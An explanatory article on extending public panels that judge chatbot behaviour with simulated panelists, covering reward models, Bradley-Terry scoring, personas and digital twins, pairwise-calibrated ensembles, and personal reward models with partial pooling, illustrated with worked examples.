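# Extending a public panel's judgments with simulated panelists and learned models of its members

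## Why a panel's verdicts are extended by models, and what the models are

A public panel is a group of people, called its *members*, who give judgments on behalf of a wider public. Some AI developers have begun to convene such panels to learn how a chatbot should behave where people's values differ, for example whether it should take a side on a disputed policy or lecture a user whose request it refuses. Each thing the members judge, such as an AI response or a pair of responses to the same request, is a *case*, and one member's judgment on one case is a *verdict*. Training an AI model on public judgments can take far more verdicts than a panel has time to give, so researchers have tried to extend panels with *simulated panelists*. These are models that predict how a particular member, or a person of a given description, would judge a case.

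### The shortage of verdicts

Suppose the 100 members of a panel all judge the same 200 cases, reading two responses in each case and picking the better one. At a minute per verdict, the panel's 20,000 verdicts take about 333 hours, or three hours and twenty minutes per member. A developer then wants to train a model on 100,000 comparisons. If every member judged every comparison at the same pace, the panel would give 10 million verdicts, which would take about 167,000 hours. Each member would spend nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

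If the developer assigned each comparison to only one member, judging the whole set would take each of the 100 members about 17 hours. But the developer would then have only one person's opinion on each case, and nobody would know whether the other 99 agreed.

Real panels face the same gap. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each, so the panel gave at most about 20,000 rankings. OpenAI then needed hundreds of thousands of rankings to search for changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The staff who knew how the document was meant to be read could not supply that many, so a reasoning model ranked the responses by applying the written rules, not by imitating the participants. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled an even larger dataset, with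 40 million pairs of responses, by combining human supervision with language-model judges.

Even with more hours, a panel could not supply every judgment needed. In a common form of training, the model writes new responses as it learns, and each needs a score immediately, so a panel cannot judge them in advance.

### Why no answer key can replace the panel

The developer needs the panel's judgments because the cases are value-laden and have no answer key. A case is value-laden when the judge has to weigh one good against another, and people who know the same facts can still weigh them differently. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study that used the prompts of OpenAI's panel, lists some of the trade-offs: neutrality against guidance, empathy against directness, and caution against helpfulness. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. No response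 can meet all the criteria for a good answer to it, because one rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for the Islamic context that explains the practice.

Evidence suggests that carelessness explains only a minority of such disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The paper treats most of the rest as legitimate variation, though telling the two apart in a given case remains difficult. The size of the problem also depends on whose labels are counted. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that software for detecting toxic comments scores 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance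 and 1 is perfect, but only 0.73 when the labels of people outside the majority are included.

The members' verdicts are the standard, not estimates of a right answer that an expert could look up. A simulated panelist is accurate when it matches what the member would have decided, and one can always test this by asking the member. The verdicts may still be unwise, and a perfect model of an ill-informed panel would give the same ill-informed verdicts.

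### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A *reward model* learns from people's comparisons or ratings to score AI responses. It is usually a language model whose last stage has been altered so that it takes in a request and a response and returns a single number. Panel members pick one response over another instead of assigning scores, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects their choices to the scores.

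The formula starts from the assumption that each response has some positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

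Training uses the formula to find scores that predict the recorded verdicts. For each verdict, the reward model scores both responses, and the formula turns those scores into the probability of the choice the member made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for 10%. The training program adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the total penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard way to build a reward model and calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences.

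Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, as a statistical survey with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and one member's 3 is not comparable with another's. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a version of the formula that multiplies the scores by a further number, β, which stands for how reliably the person picks the response he or she values more. Only the product of β and the scores can be inferred from comparisons, so a member who cares little about a case and a member who cares a good deal but answers erratically can leave the same record.

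The most important limit of using a single reward model for a whole panel is that it cannot distinguish a divided panel from an undecided one. Suppose that 70 of the 100 members prefer A to B. The model fits this best with a score difference of about 0.85, because the logistic function of 0.85 is 0.70. The same difference would fit a panel of 100 undecided members who each had a 70% chance of choosing A. A *personal reward model*, whose scores depend on which member it represents, can distinguish the two cases if each member has given enough verdicts to learn from.

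### Personas and digital twins

The other way to build a simulated panelist is to give a general-purpose language model a description of a person, called a *persona*, which may be a few demographic facts or a full survey record. In the usual procedure, as described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the researcher prompts the model with one persona after another, treats each reply as one person's answer, and adds up the replies. When the persona consists of one real person's records and the model answers new questions as that person, the result is a *digital twin*. The records can be survey answers, choices in behavioral tasks, or an interview transcript. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that none of these captures a person fully, so every twin is incomplete by design. A twin can conveniently answer before its member has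 judged a single case, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text by and about similar people. A personal reward model with no verdicts from its member has little to use except data from the rest of the panel. However, the twin's answers are also suspect, because the language model may fill gaps in the member's record with a stereotype. A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a language model further on members' recorded verdicts.

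### Four kinds of extension

"Extending the panel" can mean several things, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. The invented panel's record is like a table with a row for each of the 100 members and a column for each of the 200 cases already judged and the 100,000 training comparisons. The first 200 columns are full and the rest are empty.

Filling the empty cells means predicting *known members on new cases*. Survey researchers have long done something similar. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) separates tasks that are easy to confuse. A respondent may have skipped a question that others answered, or a survey may have left a question out in some years. In both cases, the model can learn from existing answers to that question. If nobody has ever answered the question, the model has to rely on the question's wording and on answers to other questions. Almost all training comparisons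 are of this last kind, so a good result on skipped questions is weak evidence that a model will predict them well.

Prediction for *new members on known cases* adds rows to the table. A developer might want this because 100 people are a small sample, some members have left, or the product will serve a country that had no one on the panel. The model has 100 verdicts on each case and predicts where the new member's verdict would fall among them, using whatever information it has about that person.

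For *new members on new cases*, there are no earlier verdicts from the member or on the case. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested this combination with 30 unseen respondents and 20 unseen products in one pricing task, and claims only that its method carries over within that task. Hitzig and colleagues also distinguished returning participants from new ones when they checked whether scores built from participants' written criteria matched people's rankings of new responses. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 people who had seen none of the material.

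*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) gives a scheme for these three kinds and reports an experiment showing how sparse the starting table can be. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, or about 33 each out of the 2,211 possible pairs of 67 proposals. Language models trained on part of the data then added predicted choices to small samples of the volunteers, to test whether the enlarged samples came closer to the preferences of all 267. Predicting further choices by people already in the sample helped more than predicting the choices of additional people. Gudiño-Rosero conjectures that a person's earlier choices give the model more information than demographic facts do. This seems plausible, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

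The remaining kind of prediction changes what goes into the cells, because it predicts members' *views after discussion* instead of their first views. A member who has spent a minute alone with a case may judge it differently after an hour with other members. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing principles against each other, and that better methods would need more time for deliberation. The invented panel's 20,000 verdicts are all first views, so they can't be used to train a model to predict how members change their minds, or to test its predictions. Both require records of members' verdicts before and after real discussions.

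### The procedure and its origins

From panel to trained model, the work goes through these steps:

1. Recruit the members, choose the cases and collect the verdicts, keeping some cases and some members out of the fitting for use in tests.
2. Decide what the models are to predict: single verdicts, the spread of opinion, or the panel's decision.
3. Fit reward models or build digital twins.
4. Test them on the held-out cases and members, and check whose views they get wrong.
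5. Have the simulated panelists judge the new cases, and combine their verdicts.
6. Send doubtful cases back to the human members.
7. Train the AI model against the combined verdicts, while people go on judging samples of its responses.

Much of this sequence was in place by 2017. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that, since even ethicists cannot agree on principles, a machine facing a moral dilemma should follow people's aggregated opinions. Using 18 million comparisons of unavoidable car accidents from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 per person, they set out to model each voter's preferences, merge the models into one summary, and apply a voting rule to each new dilemma. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls the general idea virtual democracy.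 Researchers who train text classifiers arrived at individual models separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) predicted each annotator's labels instead of the majority's and did as well or better on seven subjective tasks, and jury learning let the user of a classifier choose whose predicted labels should count. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), however, models of clusters of like-minded annotators outperformed both the majority vote and separate models of each annotator. Gudiño-Rosero credits César Hidalgo with introducing "augmented democracy", in which software represents citizens, in 2018. More recently, *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), called for a test of whether an agent's choices are indistinguishable from those the person would have made.

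The use of language models as respondents comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the demographic records of thousands of real participants in US surveys into short first-person backstories. They gave these to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and had it perform the same tasks as the participants. They called the result a silicon sample. Internet text does not represent the population evenly, so GPT-3's output alone cannot show how the country would vote. But the model only has to supply the probability of a vote given a backstory, because a representative survey supplies the right mix of backstories. In one test, 2,873 people read short lists of words describing Republicans or Democrats. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by a human. Argyle and colleagues limited their claim to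 groups in US politics, and wrote that it did not imply that the model could simulate a specific individual.

Later work has qualified even the claim about groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, and rose to 0.52 when the persona named the country, with large differences between questions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model that correctly described a 70–30 split when asked for the whole distribution gave the majority answer 200 times out of 200 when asked for one answer at a time. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models the background and earlier answers of people in LISS, a standing Dutch survey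 panel, and compared the output with the same people's later answers. The personas brought the simulated distribution of answers closer to the human one, especially on stable attributes and values, but were still limited in predicting any one person's answers.

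## Choosing what to predict: a member's verdict, the spread of opinion or the panel's decision

The Dutch survey personas came closer to the distribution of people's answers than to any one person's answers. A developer who extends a panel has to decide early what to predict, because the choice affects what data to collect and how to fit and test the models. The target can be each member's verdict, the spread of opinion (the share of the panel that gives each verdict), or the panel's decision, which in the simplest arrangement is the majority's preference.

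A perfect model of every member would predict all three targets, because the members' verdicts determine the spread of opinion and the spread determines the panel's decision. But real models make errors, and an error that hardly affects the prediction of one target can make the prediction of another badly wrong.

### A case that splits 60 to 40

Suppose that 60 of the 100 members approve of a response and 40 reject it, and that a model gives every member a 60% chance of approving. The predictions match the spread of opinion exactly, but they don't distinguish the members who approved from those who rejected.

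If the developer turns the probabilities into verdicts by rounding each to the likelier one, all 100 simulated members approve and the minority of 40 disappears. Drawing each verdict at random instead, with a 60% chance of approval, would produce about 60 approvals, give or take 5, but on average only 52 simulated verdicts would match what the members actually said. Rounding matches 60, so a developer who looked only at the number of matches would choose rounding, even though it removes the minority.

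Both procedures almost always get the majority right at 60 to 40, but small errors can reverse it in closer cases. If 52 members approve and 48 reject, a model that underestimates approval by four points predicts 48 to 52 and gets the majority wrong. The same bias would turn 60 to 40 into 56 to 44, leaving the majority unchanged. On a case that splits 90 to 10, a model could underestimate the majority's share by 30 points and still predict the right decision. Random draws add a further risk in close cases, which averaging the probabilities avoids. Even if the model gives every member the correct 52% probability of approving, 100 draws produce fewer than 50 approvals about 31% of the time.

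### The data and the loss for each target

To predict single verdicts, the developer needs to know who gave each verdict and to have enough verdicts from each member to learn from. The loss should be a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. The negative logarithm used to train reward models and the Brier score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the verdict, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. In the 60-to-40 case, the model that gives everyone 60% has an average Brier score of 0.24. A model that gave the approvers 90% and the rejecters 10% would score 0.01. Accuracy is not proper, because it scores a prediction of 60% the same as a prediction of 99%.

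If a share p of the members approve and the model gives all of them the same probability q, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the differences among members, and no model can reduce it without information that distinguishes them. The second term is the squared error in the spread. A model fitted to single verdicts therefore also learns the spread, even without information about who is judging.

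To predict the spread of opinion, the developer needs several verdicts on each case but not the names of the people who gave them. The loss is a distance between the predicted and observed distributions, and Xu and colleagues suggest two. Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the observed and predicted shares. It is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a verdict that some people chose, as the rounded 100-to-0 prediction does. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along a scale to match the observed ones. It suits ratings, where predicting 4 for a 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1. The developer should also check more than the average rating, because a mean of 3 on a five-point scale can come from a panel that agrees on 3 or from one that is split between 1 and 5.

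The number of judges per case limits how well anyone can measure the spread of opinion. When 60% of a population prefers a response, the shares observed in samples of four people have a variance of 0.06, so a model that always predicts 60% still shows an average squared error of 0.06. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) proved that this noise adds the same expected amount to every model's error. Researchers can therefore still rank models using few judges per case, but the measured error overstates the true error.

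To predict the panel's decision, a model has to name only one outcome per case, and the obvious measure is accuracy, or how often it names the majority's choice. But asking only a few members may not reveal that choice. If the developer asks five of the 100 members about the 60-to-40 case, most of the five will side with the minority about 31% of the time. Accuracy also counts every wrong prediction equally. Regret, which Halpern and colleagues list for all-or-nothing predictions, is the extra share of people whom the wrong choice overrules. It is 0.20 when the panel splits 60 to 40 and 0.04 when it splits 52 to 48. Regret suits a developer who cares how many people a mistake affects, while accuracy is more suitable if the developer has promised to follow the majority however narrow it is.

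### The shuffling argument

Suppose a model predicts all 100 verdicts correctly, and someone then shuffles the predictions among the members. There are still 60 approvals and 40 rejections, so the average, the spread and the panel's decision are unchanged. But on average only 52 members now have the right prediction, no more than random draws would give.

| Simulated verdicts in the 60-to-40 case | Approve–reject | Members matched, on average |
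|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone, rounded | 100–0 | 60 |
| 60% for everyone, drawn at random | about 60–40 | 52 |
| Every member's true verdict | 60–40 | 100 |
| The true verdicts, shuffled among members | 60–40 | 52 |

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this argument to separate tests of a simulated population from tests of simulated individuals. They also tried the shuffle on real data, using a language model's predictions of how 1,728 people answered 133 survey questions. They subtracted the *case average*, the average human answer to a question, from each answer and each prediction. The remainder of a person's answer is the *individual deviation*. The squared correlation between the human and predicted remainders was 4.44%. It never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 shuffles that reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study. The original predictions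 therefore contained a little information about individuals, and checking only averages or spreads would not have shown that the shuffle removed it.

Improving predictions of one target can make predictions of another worse. In the same data, training the language model on people's earlier answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the predictions followed individual deviations less well. Researchers often don't test for this. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents, of which 35 checked only averages, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions.

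Accuracy on individuals doesn't guarantee the right decision either. In the 52-to-48 case, a model could be right about 90 members and wrongly predict that the other ten, all approvers, would reject. It would then predict a vote of 42 to 58 and get the decision wrong. A perfect model's predictions, shuffled among the members, would be right about only half of them but would still give the correct decision.

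Shuffling each case separately also hides who loses repeatedly. If ten cases each split 60 to 40 and the same 40 members are always in the minority, those members lose all ten decisions. If the minorities are unrelated, a member loses four decisions on average and has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten. The spreads are the same in both situations, so a developer who has only the spreads cannot tell whether the panel contains a permanent minority.

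### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues made the spread of opinion the target for an ensemble, a weighted set of reward functions that each score responses. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer a response, six of ten equally weighted functions should score it higher. The error is the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses.

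Giving every member a reward function would satisfy the definition, but Halpern and colleagues proved that a much smaller ensemble can come close. Suppose we pick k people at random and know each person's true reward function. The share of the k who prefer a response then varies around the true share p with variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one set of k people must do as well as the average. For an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, whatever the size of the population. For a typical gap of four points, the amount that reversed the 52-to-48 case, the bound gives 157 functions.

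The proof shows that a small ensemble exists, but it doesn't help a developer find one, because nobody observes people's true reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Another theorem lets the developer remove functions that are out of line with most people, with a limited loss of calibration, but its guarantee is weak for a divided panel. If the panel splits 70 to 30 on every pair and any function counts as out of line, the theorem cannot guarantee an error below about 0.56, whereas predicting 50 to 50 for every pair would give an error of 0.04.

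Halpern and colleagues built ensembles one model at a time. They fitted the first reward model to the observed shares and each later one to the gap the ensemble still left, readjusting the weights after each addition. On each of four datasets, they trained eight models this way, all starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 3,217 to 263,256 pairs of responses. Opinion was most divided in MultiPref, where about four people judged each of 9,413 pairs and the majority averaged 63%. The votes in the largest dataset came from ten existing reward models, so only the other three datasets tested agreement with people.

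The baseline was the best possible single reward function, which always picks the majority's preferred response. On a 60-to-40 split, it assigns 100% of the vote to that response, which gives an error of 0.16. On prompts held out of training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models. A few functions together can therefore represent disagreement that a single all-or-nothing function cannot. The comparison doesn't establish that an ensemble predicts the spread better than a single Bradley-Terry model, which can also represent a 60% preference with a score difference of about 0.41.

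The ensemble adds a set of separate viewpoints, each of which ranks responses consistently and could be used to train its own AI model. It is less certain how much the viewpoints differ. In one example that Halpern and colleagues selected, five of the reward models each chose a response to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts. All five responses were cautious and neutral, and they differed mainly in tone and emphasis.

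### What anonymity saves and what it costs

Pairwise calibration does not require a record of who gave which verdict, so the developer can store verdicts without names, use datasets in which each person judged only a few cases, and avoid sorting people into groups whose members may disagree.

The drawback is that nobody can trace a reward function back to a member. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same shares on every pair, so they aim for any ensemble that fits rather than trying to recover the real one. For example, two panels might each rank three responses, A, B and C. In the first, half the members rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In the second, the members are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both panels, but B is nobody's first choice in the first panel and the first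 choice of a third of the members in the second.

A developer can remove some of this ambiguity by asking for more than pairwise choices. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied a model in which the values people place on different responses follow a joint normal distribution. They proved that the correlations between those values cannot be recovered from pairwise shares, but can be recovered from the shares of people who choose each response as the best of three. These correlations show, for instance, whether people who like A also tend to like C. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses at a time, so their rankings contain this information. In the example of A, B and C, a developer could also tell the panels apart from a record of each member's three pairwise choices.

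Anonymous judgments can sometimes be used to model individuals later. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) extracted the main directions in which preferences varied from anonymous comparisons, then asked each new user a few questions to estimate how much weight that person gave to each direction. They tested the method on simulated driving and robot-control tasks, so its value for judging text is unproven. It also postpones collecting some of the verdicts linked to individual members, and by then some members may no longer be available. Xu and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels from the start. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that first gave only average scores, now includes the individual ones.

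### Reward models with a mean and a variance

Instead of using several reward functions, a developer can have one model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In the common version, the model outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s, and a randomly chosen person's score for the response follows a normal distribution with those values. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

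Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. The attraction is that a bland response and a divisive one can have the same mean and different variances. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no such number and can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out.

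Comparisons alone may not determine the variance, however. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This does not affect which of two responses is more divisive, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give a more serious example. When all the means are equal, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the variances are, so the comparisons cannot show which response divides people. Many datasets also compare only two responses per prompt, so two means and two variances must be estimated from one observed share. More comparisons of the same kind do not necessarily help. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can separate what people value from what they happened to notice.

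As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose adding two coarse labels, which record whether a response scores above a low threshold and whether it scores above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people score a response above the low threshold and 50% score it above the high one, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for a second response are 69% and 50%, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so opinion on it is more divided.

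With these labels, Fang and colleagues report better results than other reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. But their labels came from existing reward models and language-model judges, and a single outside score for a response doesn't directly measure how much people disagree about it. A panel could supply better labels if its members rated each response as bad, acceptable or good, as well as choosing between responses.

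### Which target to choose

The developer must predict each member's verdict when predictions have to be traceable to members, either because members have a right to inspect and correct the predictions made in their names or because the developer wants to change a group's weight later. The developer must then record who gave each verdict, collect enough verdicts from each member, fit the models with a proper scoring rule, and test how well they predict each member's deviations from the panel's average. A good match to the panel's averages is not evidence that the models can stand in for particular people.

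If minorities must be counted but nobody needs to know who belongs to them, predicting the spread of opinion is enough, and anonymous verdicts will do. The developer should add up the predicted probabilities without rounding them first. Making sure that the same people don't lose every time also requires identities, or at least group labels. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring *minority regret*, which is how much worse a minority does under the shared model than under one fitted to its own preferences.

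If only the outcome matters, the developer can fit and test the models on the majority's choice or on the result of the panel's voting rule. It is still worth predicting the spread of opinion first and deriving the outcome from it, because the spread shows which decisions a bias of a few points could reverse. It also records dissent. Xu and colleagues compare this to a divided court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it.

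## Learning a reward model for each member or group

If the predictions have to be traceable to members, the developer needs personal reward models. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons. Each member of the invented panel gave only 200, so training a separate model on each member's verdicts is unlikely to work. Researchers instead fit one model to everybody's verdicts and make only a small part of it personal.

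### How jury learning models an annotator

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning for a task that resembles film recommendation. A streaming service can use other viewers' ratings to predict whether a subscriber will like a film. But a moderation model has to classify new comments that nobody has rated, so it must rely on their text.

The data came from 17,280 people, who rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

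The model predicts each rating from the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, each represented as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A language model trained on tweets produces the comment's embedding, so comments with similar content get similar numbers. Each annotator has an embedding of 32 numbers, which start at random values and are adjusted during training to help predict that person's ratings. Each group that annotators reported belonging to, by gender, race, education, political affiliation and so on, also has an embedding, trained on the ratings of everyone in the group. The group embeddings help when a person has rated few comments, and the personal embedding captures how the person differs from others in the same groups.

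The program joins the embeddings into one list and passes it through a network that both adds and multiplies inputs. The multiplication allows the annotator's identity to matter more for some comments than for others. For example, two annotators might agree about insults but disagree about jokes on religion. The network predicts a rating, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

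On 5,000 comments held out of training, the predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average. A shared model, which predicts one rating per comment for everybody, had an average error of 0.90. When Gordon and colleagues removed the personal embeddings and kept the group embeddings, the error was 0.81. Without the personal embeddings, the model kept only about a third of its improvement over the shared model.

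Some of the remaining gain may have little to do with values, because some people give higher ratings to everything. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each annotator made predictions far more accurate. They compared their model with the shared and group-only versions but not with such a correction, so their results don't show how much of the gain it would have achieved. A panel that compares pairs of responses wouldn't benefit from the correction, because a member's general strictness lowers both scores equally. The test also covers only known members on new cases, and a person outside the training data has no personal embedding.

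To see whether individual models would change decisions, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 content moderators each to allocate the 12 seats of a jury by gender, race and political affiliation, and could use 16 of the juries. The system drew annotators who fitted the seats, predicted their ratings and combined the predictions. On average, 13.6% of decisions differed from the shared model's. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose outcome changed, and 37.2% of the time about the others. The 13.6% reflects both the juries' different composition from the original pool of annotators and the greater accuracy of the individual models. For the kinds of people the moderators chose, the individual models' average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the shared model.

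### Shared scoring functions and personal weights

Most later work on AI responses uses a simpler structure. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few scoring functions. Each function v takes in a request and a response and returns a number. Member i has a weight w for each of the K functions, and the member's score for response A is

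r_i(A) = w_i1 v_1(A) + w_i2 v_2(A) + … + w_iK v_K(A).

Freedman writes this as w times V, where V stands for all the functions together. LoRe is short for low-rank reward modeling. "Low-rank" describes a table with a row for each member and a column for each response. The table has low rank if every row is a mixture of the same few rows, and a few entries can then determine a whole row.

Suppose two members share two reward functions. The first function scores A above B by 1.2, and the second scores A below B by 0.8. One member weights the functions 0.75 and 0.25, so the difference between A and B is 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 67% chance that this member prefers A. The other member weights them 0.2 and 0.8, so the difference is 0.24 − 0.64 = −0.4, and the chance is 40%.

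Training finds the functions that best explain the recorded verdicts, so nobody has to decide beforehand what the functions measure. People can try to interpret them later. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function. On data from simulated users, this produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which were close to the traits used to create those users.

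Bose and colleagues require each member's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. In the example, this keeps every member's chance of preferring A between 31% and 77%. If both functions scored A higher, the model could not predict that anyone would prefer B. In value-laden cases, one member may dislike a response for exactly the reason another likes it, and the model can represent this conflict only by learning a function and something close to its opposite. Freedman drops the restriction and allows negative weights.

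Training fits the functions and the weights together. If member i gave n_i verdicts, it looks for the V and the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_i · [V(chosen) − V(rejected)])).

The inner sum is over the member's comparisons, and each term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for one comparison. Dividing by n_i gives every member equal influence on the functions, no matter how many verdicts they have given.

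This approach needs less data from each member because only a small part of the model is personal. In the experiments by Bose and colleagues, an existing reward model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and each scoring function is a weighted sum of them. With five functions, the invented panel would need 20,480 shared weights and five more for each member. A separate function for each of the 100 members would require 409,600 weights, and each member's 200 verdicts would have to determine 4,096 of them.

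Fitting V and the weights together is difficult because both are unknown and the model multiplies them, so training can settle on different solutions depending on where it starts. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from a standard matrix decomposition of the table of verdicts. The decomposition requires many people to have judged the same cases, which is true of the invented panel but not of most public datasets.

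Adding a new member is much easier. The developer collects some comparisons from the person, keeps V fixed, and finds the weights that best explain the person's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression with only K unknowns, and training no longer depends on good starting values.

### Whether ten comparisons are enough

Shenfeld and colleagues report that ten comparisons are enough to infer a new user's weights, and Freedman cites this figure as a reason why adding jurors takes little data. The evidence comes mostly from simulated people. In one dataset, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise or verbose answers. The other dataset started from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses in their own conversations. Participants in PRISM did not judge the same prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add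 50 judgments per prompt. On both datasets, personal weights fitted to fewer than ten answers predicted choices better than a shared model did. But a simulated user built from two traits nearly satisfies the low-rank assumption by design.

In the test on real people, 28 volunteers each chose between two responses to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices, rather than ten, set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adjusted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). They compared it only with the default response, not with one adjusted to another volunteer's weights, so some of the preference could reflect changes that most people like. The scoring functions also came from the simulated users, whose preferences concerned traits such as length and formality, so the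 result is weak evidence about disputes over values.

A rough calculation shows why no single number of comparisons can be enough. In the two-function example, the weights add up to 1, so only the first weight is unknown. Moving it from 0 to 1 changes the score difference by d = 2.0, from −0.8 to 1.2. After n similar comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about

1 / √(n p(1 − p) d²),

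where p is the member's chance of preferring A. If the true weight is 0.75, then p is 0.67 and ten comparisons give a standard error of 0.34, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. An error of that size could lower the predicted preference from 67% to about 50%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 113 comparisons.

More revealing pairs make it possible to estimate a person's weights from far fewer comparisons. If the first function scored A above B by 3 and the second scored A below B by 3, ten comparisons would bring the standard error down to 0.14. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose each new pair to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. In their experiments, 15 chosen pairs worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Additional functions make the task harder because each one adds an unknown weight per person. With 40 answers per user on the augmented PRISM data,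 using more than six functions brought little improvement.

The standard error in the first example would be smaller for the invented panel, at about 0.08 with 200 verdicts from a member.

### Partial pooling

A new member, or one who has skipped most cases, still needs a usable prediction. The developer could rely on the member's own few verdicts, which are noisy, or treat the member as average, which ignores them. *Partial pooling* is a compromise, in which the estimate starts at the panel's average and moves toward the member's own verdicts as their number grows. For a single weight, the standard formula is

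pooled estimate = average + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (own estimate − average).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true weights among members, and e is the standard error of this member's own estimate. Suppose the panel's average weight on the first function is 0.5, s is 0.2, and the estimate from a member's ten verdicts alone is 0.9. With e at 0.34, the pooled estimate is 0.60. If the 0.9 came from 100 verdicts instead, e would fall to about 0.11 and the pooled estimate would be 0.81. The predicted chance that the member prefers A would be 60% after ten verdicts and 69% after 100, compared with 73% if the developer used 0.9 without pooling.

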